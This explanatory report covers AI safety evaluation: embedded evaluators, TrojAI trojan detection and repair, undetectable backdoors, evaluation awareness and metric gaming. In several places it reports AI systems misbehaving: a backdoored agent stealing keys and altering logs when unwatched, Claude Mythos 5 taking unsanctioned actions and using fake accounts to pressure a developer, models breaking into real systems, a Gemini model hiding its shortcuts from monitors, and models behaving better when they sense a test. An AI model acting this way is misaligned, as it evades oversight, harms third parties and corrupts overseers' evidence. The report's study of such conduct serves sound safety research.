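Two leading developers began admitting outside evaluators in the fall of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators access similar to an employee's and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

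Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace and equipment at the company. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

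OpenAI followed on November 16 with a pilot, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organizations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Two of the assessors have described their terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls over them. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the relevant reasoning. Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how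 well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.

These terms fall short of what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion. IARPA's tests are narrow too, so a narrow scope isn't always a defect. The important difference is who sets the scope. IARPA defines its tests without needing the performers' agreement, whereas OpenAI's assessors had to agree theirs with the company they were assessing.

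A more basic objection is that such evaluators are not independent at all. In September, before Anthropic had announced its detailed terms, Gyges (2026) answered no to the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The essay argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

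Social ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and disclosing them helps readers judge the work. The risk of losing access is a more serious concern, because an embedded evaluator that angers its host may no longer have models to evaluate. In TrojAI, NIST could give a team a very low score without losing access to the test models.

Payment can create the same pressure. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and both expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though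 the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

A public agency could fund independent evaluators, and IARPA already routinely sets aside money for evaluation. The evaluators would then not depend on the developer for money, but they would still need its permission to access the models. An agency could make access a condition of its research contracts, though a company with billions in revenue might not apply.

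### A finding without its evidence

METR's first major report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how redaction works in practice. The report, published on November 5, covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty.

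Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

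The British Parliament could not see the evidence either. The chair of the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and said the company was still assessing the trade-off.

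Redaction does not always do this much damage. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is unusually valuable to competitors, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, outsiders will find it hardest to check the findings that rely most on a company's trade secrets.

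TrojAI also kept its test data secret, but its evaluators chose what to hide, to keep the test fair, whereas Anthropic chose what to hide in an assessment of itself. METR's right to disclose the redactions is valuable because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A program manager would still struggle to use such a report to choose between two safety methods, because neither method's team could examine the evidence or repeat the work.

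### NIST's sequestered tests for AI models

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which applies TrojAI's basic arrangement to AI models themselves. Organizations contribute private data and a task, and developers submit models. NIST (2026) runs the models on data their developers have never seen, so that nobody can train a model on the test. It publishes each model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that is not classified.

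The program began with three tasks and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* explains that the tasks involve analyzing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests, but it has set no dates for the later phases and will expand as its capacity and outside interest allow. It warns against expecting a score on one of the current tasks to carry over to new data or a different task.

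The three tasks measure whether a model is good at a particular job, which could help with AI assurance when a buyer needs a model for that same job. None of them tests for backdoors, deception or other safety problems. NIST could add safety tests later if someone contributed the data and a way to score them. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects its model to do badly can decline to submit it.

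## What TrojAI achieved and where its measurements misled

TrojAI's teams tried many ways of finding trojans and came to rely on two. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of tampering in a model's weights, without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backward to an input that sets off the hidden behavior. Detectors of both kinds often scored above 0.9 on ROC-AUC, which became the program's main measure, and in one round of language models four detectors scored a perfect 1. A further test on leftover models showed that some of the four performed poorly on trojans that were only slightly different.

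### How the two methods work

A trojan changes a model's weights, and sometimes the change is easy to see. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each class, which determines how much each feature counts toward that class. If a trigger is meant to make the model classify any road sign as a speed limit sign, an unusually wide range of features has to count toward "speed limit", so the weights in that row have a larger sum than those in other rows. A team at the University of California San Diego flagged such rows with a standard statistical test for outliers.

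Most weight analysis is less specific. Reese and colleagues describe a detector from the International Computer Science Institute that calculates summary statistics for each layer, such as the largest and average weights. It then learns from labeled sample models which combinations go with trojans. The detector took about ten minutes to process one malware round, but it can't work without labeled samples.

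Trigger inversion takes more computation. To test whether a model confuses stop signs with speed limit signs, a detector pastes a random patch onto pictures of stop signs. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would move the model's answer toward "speed limit" and uses the result to adjust the patch. It repeats this many times while keeping the patch small. If a small patch then changes the answer for nearly every stop sign, the model may well have a trojan.

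The detector may have to try this for every pair of classes. Object detectors are even slower to check, because they consider many possible boxes in each picture. Existing methods took about 50 hours per model, but one round allowed only ten minutes. ODSCAN, a detector from Purdue University researchers and others, dropped unpromising boxes early and finished in a few hundred seconds.

Words cannot be changed in small steps as pixels can, so the same group's PICCOLO treats an unknown word as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and adjusts the proportions until likely trigger words stand out. For large language models, the group built BAIT, which searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. Given the first word of that response, a model trained to produce it assigns each following word a probability near 1. BAIT tries every possible first word and flags the model if it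 continues one of them with suspiciously high probabilities.

Reese and colleagues give ROC-AUCs for both methods in five rounds. The weight analysis scores all come from the detector described above, and the trigger inversion scores are the best they list for that method.

| Round | Labeled samples | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
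| Agents avoiding lava, July 2023 | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Agents avoiding randomly placed lava, August 2023 | 222 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The scores for agents fit only loosely under trigger inversion, because SRI International's detector measured how strongly an agent's choices depended on its observations and did not reconstruct a trigger.

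Weight analysis also scored 0.99 on models that detect malware in PDF files. Those models and the Android ones were small, and each round had 120 samples. The botnet round had larger models and 48 samples, which probably explains much of the drop to 0.72. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis generally worked less well as models grew. Its cross-entropy in the botnet round was 0.97, which is worse than a detector would get by always outputting 50%.

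Part of its success also came from how the evaluators made the models. Anyone can reorder the neurons in a network, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. A detector that compares weights position by position will then compare unrelated neurons. Sorting the weights by size avoids this. On simple image models from a separate contest in 2022, where each network started from random weights, sorting raised one detector's score from 0.54 to 0.87. But on one type of road-sign model from TrojAI's September 2022 round, sorting lowered it from 1 to 0.80. TrojAI's developers typically started such models from the same pretrained networks, so the neurons were already in matching order. An attacker could have removed that advantage by shuffling the neurons.

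Trigger inversion also gives an analyst a candidate trigger to look at, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. But the candidate may not help much. In a 2024 competition, the Software Engineering Institute, one of TrojAI's evaluation partners, entered a tool meant to make reconstructed triggers easier to recognize. When 100 people chose from eight answers, 92% recognized a clownfish, but only 5% recognized a wood-grain texture.

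### A perfect score on 12 models

The four perfect scores came in the language-model round of April 2024, which had 12 test models. If half of them had trojans, a detector that ranked the models at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score, so the four scores almost certainly didn't come from guessing. But a detector with only a 78% chance of classifying each model correctly would get all 12 right about once in 20 attempts. A detector could therefore get a perfect score on such a small test and still be too unreliable for a buyer to depend on.

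There is better evidence for BAIT, one of the four. Its developers tested it on 125 language models, most of which they had trojaned or fine-tuned themselves, and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods. BAIT evidently finds trojans that produce a fixed response.

The Software Engineering Institute then tested whether the detectors could find less reliable trojans. It picked 12 models that NIST had trained but left out of the round. All 12 still did well on ordinary questions, but none of their triggers reached the official 95% success rate. The researchers ran each team's best detector on these models. The four detectors with perfect official scores got very different results, and the worst of them did no better than guessing.

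This set was also too small to measure the loss precisely. In a test with six trojaned and six clean models, a detector that ranks one trojaned model below all the clean ones gets 6 of the 36 pairs wrong, which lowers its score by 0.17. Three such mistakes would lower a perfect score to 0.5, though a detector that could reliably find these trojans would be very unlikely to make three.

The same researchers had a much more reassuring result for the question-answering models of August 2023. The official test had 240 models, and the researchers ran every detector the teams had submitted by March 2024. They scored each trojan from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's answer matched the one the attacker wanted. The official trojans had to score above 0.75, while most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Yet the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05.

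Weak trojans are therefore not always harder to find, and something else may have made the language models difficult. Another of the institute's experiments suggests it may have been how the trojans were planted. Using 40 models trained for the April 2024 round, its researchers tested how easily a simple formula could recognize from a model's internal activity that a known trojan was active. Trojans that worked more often were easier to recognize, but mostly because of how the evaluators had planted them. When the hidden response came straight after the trigger in training, the formula's average ROC-AUC was 0.998. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865, and more reliable trojans were no easier to recognize. Recognizing a known trojan is easier than finding an unknown one, so this is only a clue. If this explanation is right, the detectors had adapted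 to one way of planting trojans, and the success rate was partly a side effect of the planting method.

Whatever the cause, the official scores would not have helped a program manager decide which of the four teams to drop that summer. A manager who took the perfect scores to mean the problem was solved would have stopped too early. The extra test that exposed the difference required few extra resources because it used models rejected under the official criteria. A future program could run such a test in every round by keeping some models that narrowly miss those criteria.

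### Overfitting and natural trojans

Reese and colleagues describe overfitting as a constant problem. The detectors worked fairly well on new model architectures and new source data, but they were very sensitive to other details, such as the type of trigger and the settings the evaluators had used in training. Much of the teams' effort therefore went into tuning a detector for one round. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of a single team, although the gains from combining them did not always carry over to the holdout data.

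Methods also transferred poorly between kinds of AI. One of SRI's approaches scored 0.90 on road-sign classifiers and 0.91 on PDF malware detectors, but 0.51 on the object detectors of February 2023. Transfer worked better between similar tasks. SRI's detector for agents that avoid lava scored 0.98 without retuning on the version with randomly placed lava. An agency that wants to check a new kind of model should therefore expect to pay for more research, even if a detector exists for an older kind.

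Some clean models also had weaknesses that worked much like trojans. A model whose training images show cows only on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it. These "natural trojans", as Reese and colleagues call them, caused many of the false alarms that the teams had to filter out. One filter, Ex-Ray, checks whether a suspicious patch merely imitates the features that normally distinguish two classes and, if so, classifies the patch as natural. This raised the accuracy of one existing detector by 17–41%.

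Reese and colleagues write in the final report that TrojAI overcame the problem of natural trojans, but elsewhere in the report they list a reliable way of telling them from malicious ones as a subject for future research. The second statement is more convincing, because the Ex-Ray paper found that natural triggers are common in models without special training against adversarial examples, and many models outside the program have had no such training. The discovery of natural trojans is still useful for AI safety, because a tool that finds them can help a developer repair a flaw that nobody planted.

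TrojAI's evaluators also looked for a problem that worries safety researchers more directly, the "treacherous turn". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term for an AI system that behaves well until people can no longer stop it. The evaluators put agents in simple simulations that rewarded such a turn and included a signal representing an observer. No agent developed the behavior on its own, but the evaluators could easily train it into agents, as they did with other trojans. They could therefore have built a test for detecting planted treachery, but they had no natural cases to compare with the planted ones.

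### Backdoors that no efficient method can detect

TrojAI's scores cover only trojans that its evaluators knew how to plant. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors would escape every efficient detector, meaning any detector whose computing time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. The proofs assume, as modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

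Their first construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model and activates the backdoor by hiding a valid signature in slight changes to an input. Someone who can only send the model inputs and read its answers would have to forge a signature to find such an input, which is infeasible as long as secure signatures exist. But TrojAI's detectors could also inspect the model's code and weights, where the signature check might be visible.

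The second construction is secure even against a detector that has the weights and the training data. Some simple models start with a large set of random numbers, which stay fixed while the rest of the model learns. The attacker trains the model honestly but replaces those numbers with ones that only look random and contain a hidden pattern. Anyone who could efficiently tell the replacements from truly random numbers could also solve continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple neural network with random weights, using a different assumption. Neither proof covers the deep networks in TrojAI, whose weights all change in training.

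If the theorems' assumptions hold, nobody can build an efficient detector that works for every model and every attacker. Detection may still work against ordinary attackers, since they may use methods that leave traces. TrojAI's scores don't show how its detectors would do against an attacker who used cryptography, and Reese and colleagues leave such trojans to future research.

### Repair without a guarantee

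Reese and colleagues cite Goldwasser's work as evidence that repair could be practical even where detection is not. An owner might disable a trojan without finding it, for example by altering each input slightly so that a delicate trigger stops working.

Some repairs of image classifiers worked well. SRI trained a separate network to correct a classifier's internal activity, using 300 clean pictures for reference. On the road-sign models, this cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean pictures at 96%. Removing suspect weights did much worse, with a Fidelity of 0.52, compared with more than 0.9 for SRI's method.

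Language models were harder to repair. On the December 2024 leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry had a Fidelity of 0.52, and its repaired models still showed the hidden behavior on 66% of triggered inputs. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method is guaranteed to remove a trojan completely. They also cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write vulnerable code when the prompt indicated a certain year. The behavior survived standard safety training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better.

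The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete. One round had four perfect scores, but its trojans used fixed phrases and fixed responses. Keltin Grimes, one of TrojAI's evaluators, and colleagues have since planted trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the question. A detector can't find these by searching for a phrase. "Obsolete" is probably too strong for BAIT, which still works on the trojans it was built for, but a buyer can't know whether an attacker has used one of those.

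### Papers, datasets and the missing users

TrojAI's researchers published enough papers to need an appendix in the final report, and their field grew from almost nothing into an established specialty over the same years. *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, an article in the magazine of AFCEA, a defense and intelligence association, reports the program manager's view that TrojAI was influencing related science before it finished. Reese and colleagues say that its datasets have become a standard in AI safety research. Both judgments come from people who ran the program, and TrojAI did not necessarily cause the field's growth.

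Reese and colleagues acknowledge that fewer outsiders took part than the organizers had hoped. Researchers could download the models and work on them without submitting a detector, so the datasets may have had more influence than the public leaderboard.

The 2022 contest mentioned above, which *The Trojan Detection Challenge* describes, had a track for evasive trojans, which shows outside interest in the problem. TrojAI's call had excluded work on new attacks of that sort, but some of its researchers later developed one while studying why trigger inversion works. Their method, GRASP, trains trojans in a way that defeats trigger inversion. A future program could pay one group to plant trojans and another to find them, so that the test gets harder as the detectors improve.

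Evidence of operational use is much thinner. IARPA describes the goal as software that users can easily integrate and that detects trojans quickly and accurately before an AI system goes into service. IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024) says only that engineers could "potentially" identify trojaned systems this way. The program did try its detectors on models from public repositories, but the final report's section on commercial and governmental impact is mostly about future threats and names no agency that uses a TrojAI detector. Intelligence agencies may not want to reveal which models they check or how, so the omission is weak evidence that no agency uses one. Even so, the public case for TrojAI's success rests on its research.

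### A problem that kept changing

The argument for copying IARPA assumes that a problem doesn't change much during a program. IARPA presented TrojAI to potential applicants in February 2019, the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. On its original two-year schedule, the program would have ended in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The extension gave the evaluators time to add large language models, but only three of the 27 rounds included them, and the first of those came 14 months after Meta released LLaMA.

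TrojAI benefited from a basic question that stayed the same while the models changed. Buyers in 2024, as in 2020, needed to know whether a finished model had a trojan. The managers could therefore move from road-sign classifiers to malware detectors and later to language models without starting a new program. Some ideas also carried over. BAIT works very differently from a search for colored patches, but both try to reconstruct part of the attack from the model's behavior.

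Because of this flexibility, the teams had to adapt their detectors again and again, and progress was hard to measure. The best trigger inversion score was 0.91 in the first image round and 1 in the language-model round of April 2024, but the tasks were so different that the increase does not show that detection improved. Repeating one old round every year with new hidden models would have given the managers a fixed point of comparison.

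AI agents are a more serious challenge because they change the threat model. TrojAI assumed that a buyer inspects a finished model once, before using it. An agent may keep a memory, read files and use other software, and Reese and colleagues describe attacks that enter through each of these after the buyer has accepted the model. They also describe an experimental agent with a backdoor that stole private keys and altered the logs when it concluded that nobody was supervising it. That conclusion was the trigger, so an attacker would not need to supply any particular wording. More rounds of the same kind would not have been enough to cover such attacks, because the evaluators would also have had to monitor agents at work. TrojAI ended before agents became common. Reese and colleagues write that it "feels" as if the program ended too soon, and that other programs at DARPA and IARPA are looking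 to continue its work.

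## Why some safety problems resist benchmarks

TrojAI's evaluators knew which models had trojans because they had planted them. For many of the problems that most worry AI safety researchers, nobody has known correct answers to test against. An agency that funds only what it can score may therefore draw money and talent toward problems with good tests, whether or not those problems matter most. This objection to metric-driven funding combines at least five arguments, some of which have better answers than others.

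### Hidden aims have no answer key

A program manager might want a detector for hidden aims, which are goals that a model pursues and conceals from its developer. To calculate a ROC-AUC, the evaluators need some models that have a hidden aim and some that don't. They can't sort existing models into these groups, because a model that behaves well may have no hidden aim or may be hiding one successfully. TrojAI's labels recorded whether somebody had planted a trojan, but nobody plants an aim that emerges during training, so evaluators have no similar record to use as a label.

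TrojAI's evaluators had this problem with the "treacherous turn". They could train simulated agents to exhibit it, but never saw it arise on its own. A detector tested on these agents might only be recognizing traces of that training.

Without ground truth, a developer has to argue for safety in words. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Four supporting claims concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training its current models received, and its tests of those models. Anthropic words two of these claims as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion is stronger than any of the claims supporting it.

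That is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are independent. If each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of four, together they would cut them by a factor of 256. But if all four depended on the assumption that a model can't fool Anthropic's tests, the true reduction could be close to a factor of four. No score can settle how much the evidence overlaps, so a reader has to judge it.

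IARPA has started programs before the answers needed to score them existed. In its forecasting contest, ACE, participants forecast future events, and the evaluators waited to see what happened. Waiting is a poor way to learn whether an AI system has a hidden aim, though, because the event that reveals it might be a disaster. The main alternative is to plant hidden aims on purpose, but these may not resemble aims that arise naturally.

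### Models that notice the test

Language models, unlike road-sign classifiers, can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.83, well above guessing but below the human baseline of 0.92.

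This evaluation awareness undermines a test only if it changes the model's behavior. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that it does in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against deception, and its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated that reasoning, making the model more aware of being tested reduced covert actions, and making it less aware increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

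The same ambiguity affected a government's test results in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognized they were being tested, so a program manager who had paid for the training would not know whether it had worked.

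Evaluators have found no easy solution to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR (2026) warned in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that this awareness might be weakening Anthropic's alignment tests, which had also missed some misbehavior. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

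Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A model that behaves well only when it thinks its actions have real consequences can do damage if it wrongly believes it is in a simulation.

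A fairly good answer to this argument is that researchers can measure evaluation awareness itself. A program could pay teams to build tests that models cannot distinguish from ordinary work. It could score the tests by ROC-AUC, the metric Needham and colleagues used to score models, with a target close to 0.5, which is chance level. However, a model may recognize a test and not report it when asked, so evaluators would need to check its behavior or internal activity as well as its answers.

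### When the measure becomes a target

Most safety measures are proxies, and a proxy can track what matters well until someone optimizes for it. Google found an example by accident while training a Gemini model. It meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

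The training had made the model's written reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing, which also makes any monitor that reads it less reliable. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large gain in safety. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That rule is hard to keep in practice. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic, in its August report, disclosed that its own models' reasoning had been exposed to grading pressure.

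Published benchmarks may face similar pressure. Cotra of METR, which investigates such questions, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. A company could answer this concern by showing that it kept the benchmarks out of training.

IARPA's structure partly remedies the problem, because performers never see the sequestered data and cannot train on it. But their funding depends on the score, so they can still gain by optimizing for the score itself, as when TrojAI's performers learned to clip their detectors' outputs. A second measure that doesn't affect anyone's funding makes this easier to catch. Google could see what had gone wrong because it had also measured the shortcuts the model did not mention. TrojAI's holdout set had a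 similar purpose.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A model's safety score may also rise just because the model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*, a name for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They tested dozens of models on ordinary benchmarks and combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted average that captured the most variation between models. They then measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

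Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed general capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgments. More capable models did worse on safety in a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, as one would expect, because they know more. The link to capability also depended on the scoring formula. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, followed capability closely, because a model that knows more answers gets a better score even if it is no better at judging its own confidence. Calibration error, which compares stated confidence with the actual rate of correct answers, followed capability much less closely.

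The models in that study are now old, so the exact correlations are weak evidence about current ones. For a later review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined and measured qualities such as safety and robustness. The review did not repeat the correlation test, so it doesn't show whether newer safety benchmarks depend less on capability.

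A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a model that makes fewer factual errors is safer for some uses. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable, so a government that funds work to raise such a score may be paying for progress it would have got for free. This is probably the easiest of the five arguments to answer. An evaluator can give every team the same model to work on, as TrojAI did in its repair rounds, so that differences in the scores come from the teams' methods. A program manager can also run the correlation test before choosing a metric.

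### A search that finds nothing

A search can easily miss a problem, so finding none is reassuring only if the search would probably have found one that existed. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins described above by using an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and in August Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in among them while assembling material for METR.

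Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is far better than the first scan, but finding the four again is weak evidence that the search would catch others. Anthropic already knew what these four looked like, and a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about once in 16 attempts.

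A developer's overall assessment of risk has the same weakness on a larger scale. In its August report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

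How much a developer's report of low risk should reassure a reader depends on how often the developer's methods would rate a high risk as low, and nobody has measured that error rate. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods will rate the risk as low 95% of the time when it really is low. If they would also rate it as low 80% of the time when it is high, the report reduces the reader's 10% only to 8.6%. If they would make that mistake just 10% of the time, the report reduces it to 1.2%.

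The three reviewers work at METR and described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. More access doesn't necessarily remove the uncertainty. METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

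Advocates of IARPA's model can answer that evaluators can measure a search's error rate by hiding known cases in the material and counting how many the search finds. This works for break-ins in transcripts, but less well for a verdict on catastrophic risk, which rests on many kinds of evidence and much judgment.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different use for a number, deciding when developers should stop. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for a shared safety standard based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that might come next. Log-perplexity is the cross-entropy TrojAI used for its detectors, applied to the probabilities the model gave the tokens that actually came next. A model that gives the right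 token a probability of 50% every time has a log-perplexity of 0.69.

Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities once OpenAI's models reached a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning.

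A computer can calculate log-perplexity without any judgment about what counts as a dangerous capability, and the measure can reveal a change in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed the figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

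But developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes the log-perplexity they report. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with penalties that add up to 140. The model whose developer divides the passage into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.4, while the one whose developer divides it into 140 has a log-perplexity of 1.0 and appears closer to the limit. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard, and they are right, since developers can divide the total by the number of characters instead.

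Perplexity's omissions are much harder to fix. The metric measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from training after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity would have missed almost all of it.

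Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, also thought a developer could easily game it by raising a model's perplexity while barely reducing its useful abilities. Manheim replied that most other plausible metrics are easier to game, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

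An evaluator could reduce gaming by holding the test text itself. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which it can't share with competitors without exposing its code and letting them train on it. NIST's sequestered tests would suit this task well. They would not solve the larger problem that the proposal has a number for capability but none for the monitoring milestone that would let developers continue. Stein-Perlman objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

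In September, Anthropic had suggested other measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. Oversight of agents is the closest of these to safety, but a company could oversee most of its agents' actions and miss the few that mattered.

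### Unsafe conduct that evaluators can count

Some of the most worrying behavior is easy to score because evaluators can see the model do it. In AISI's hacking test, for example, evaluators could count the runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. A program manager could use such counts to compare training methods, although a low count may partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested.

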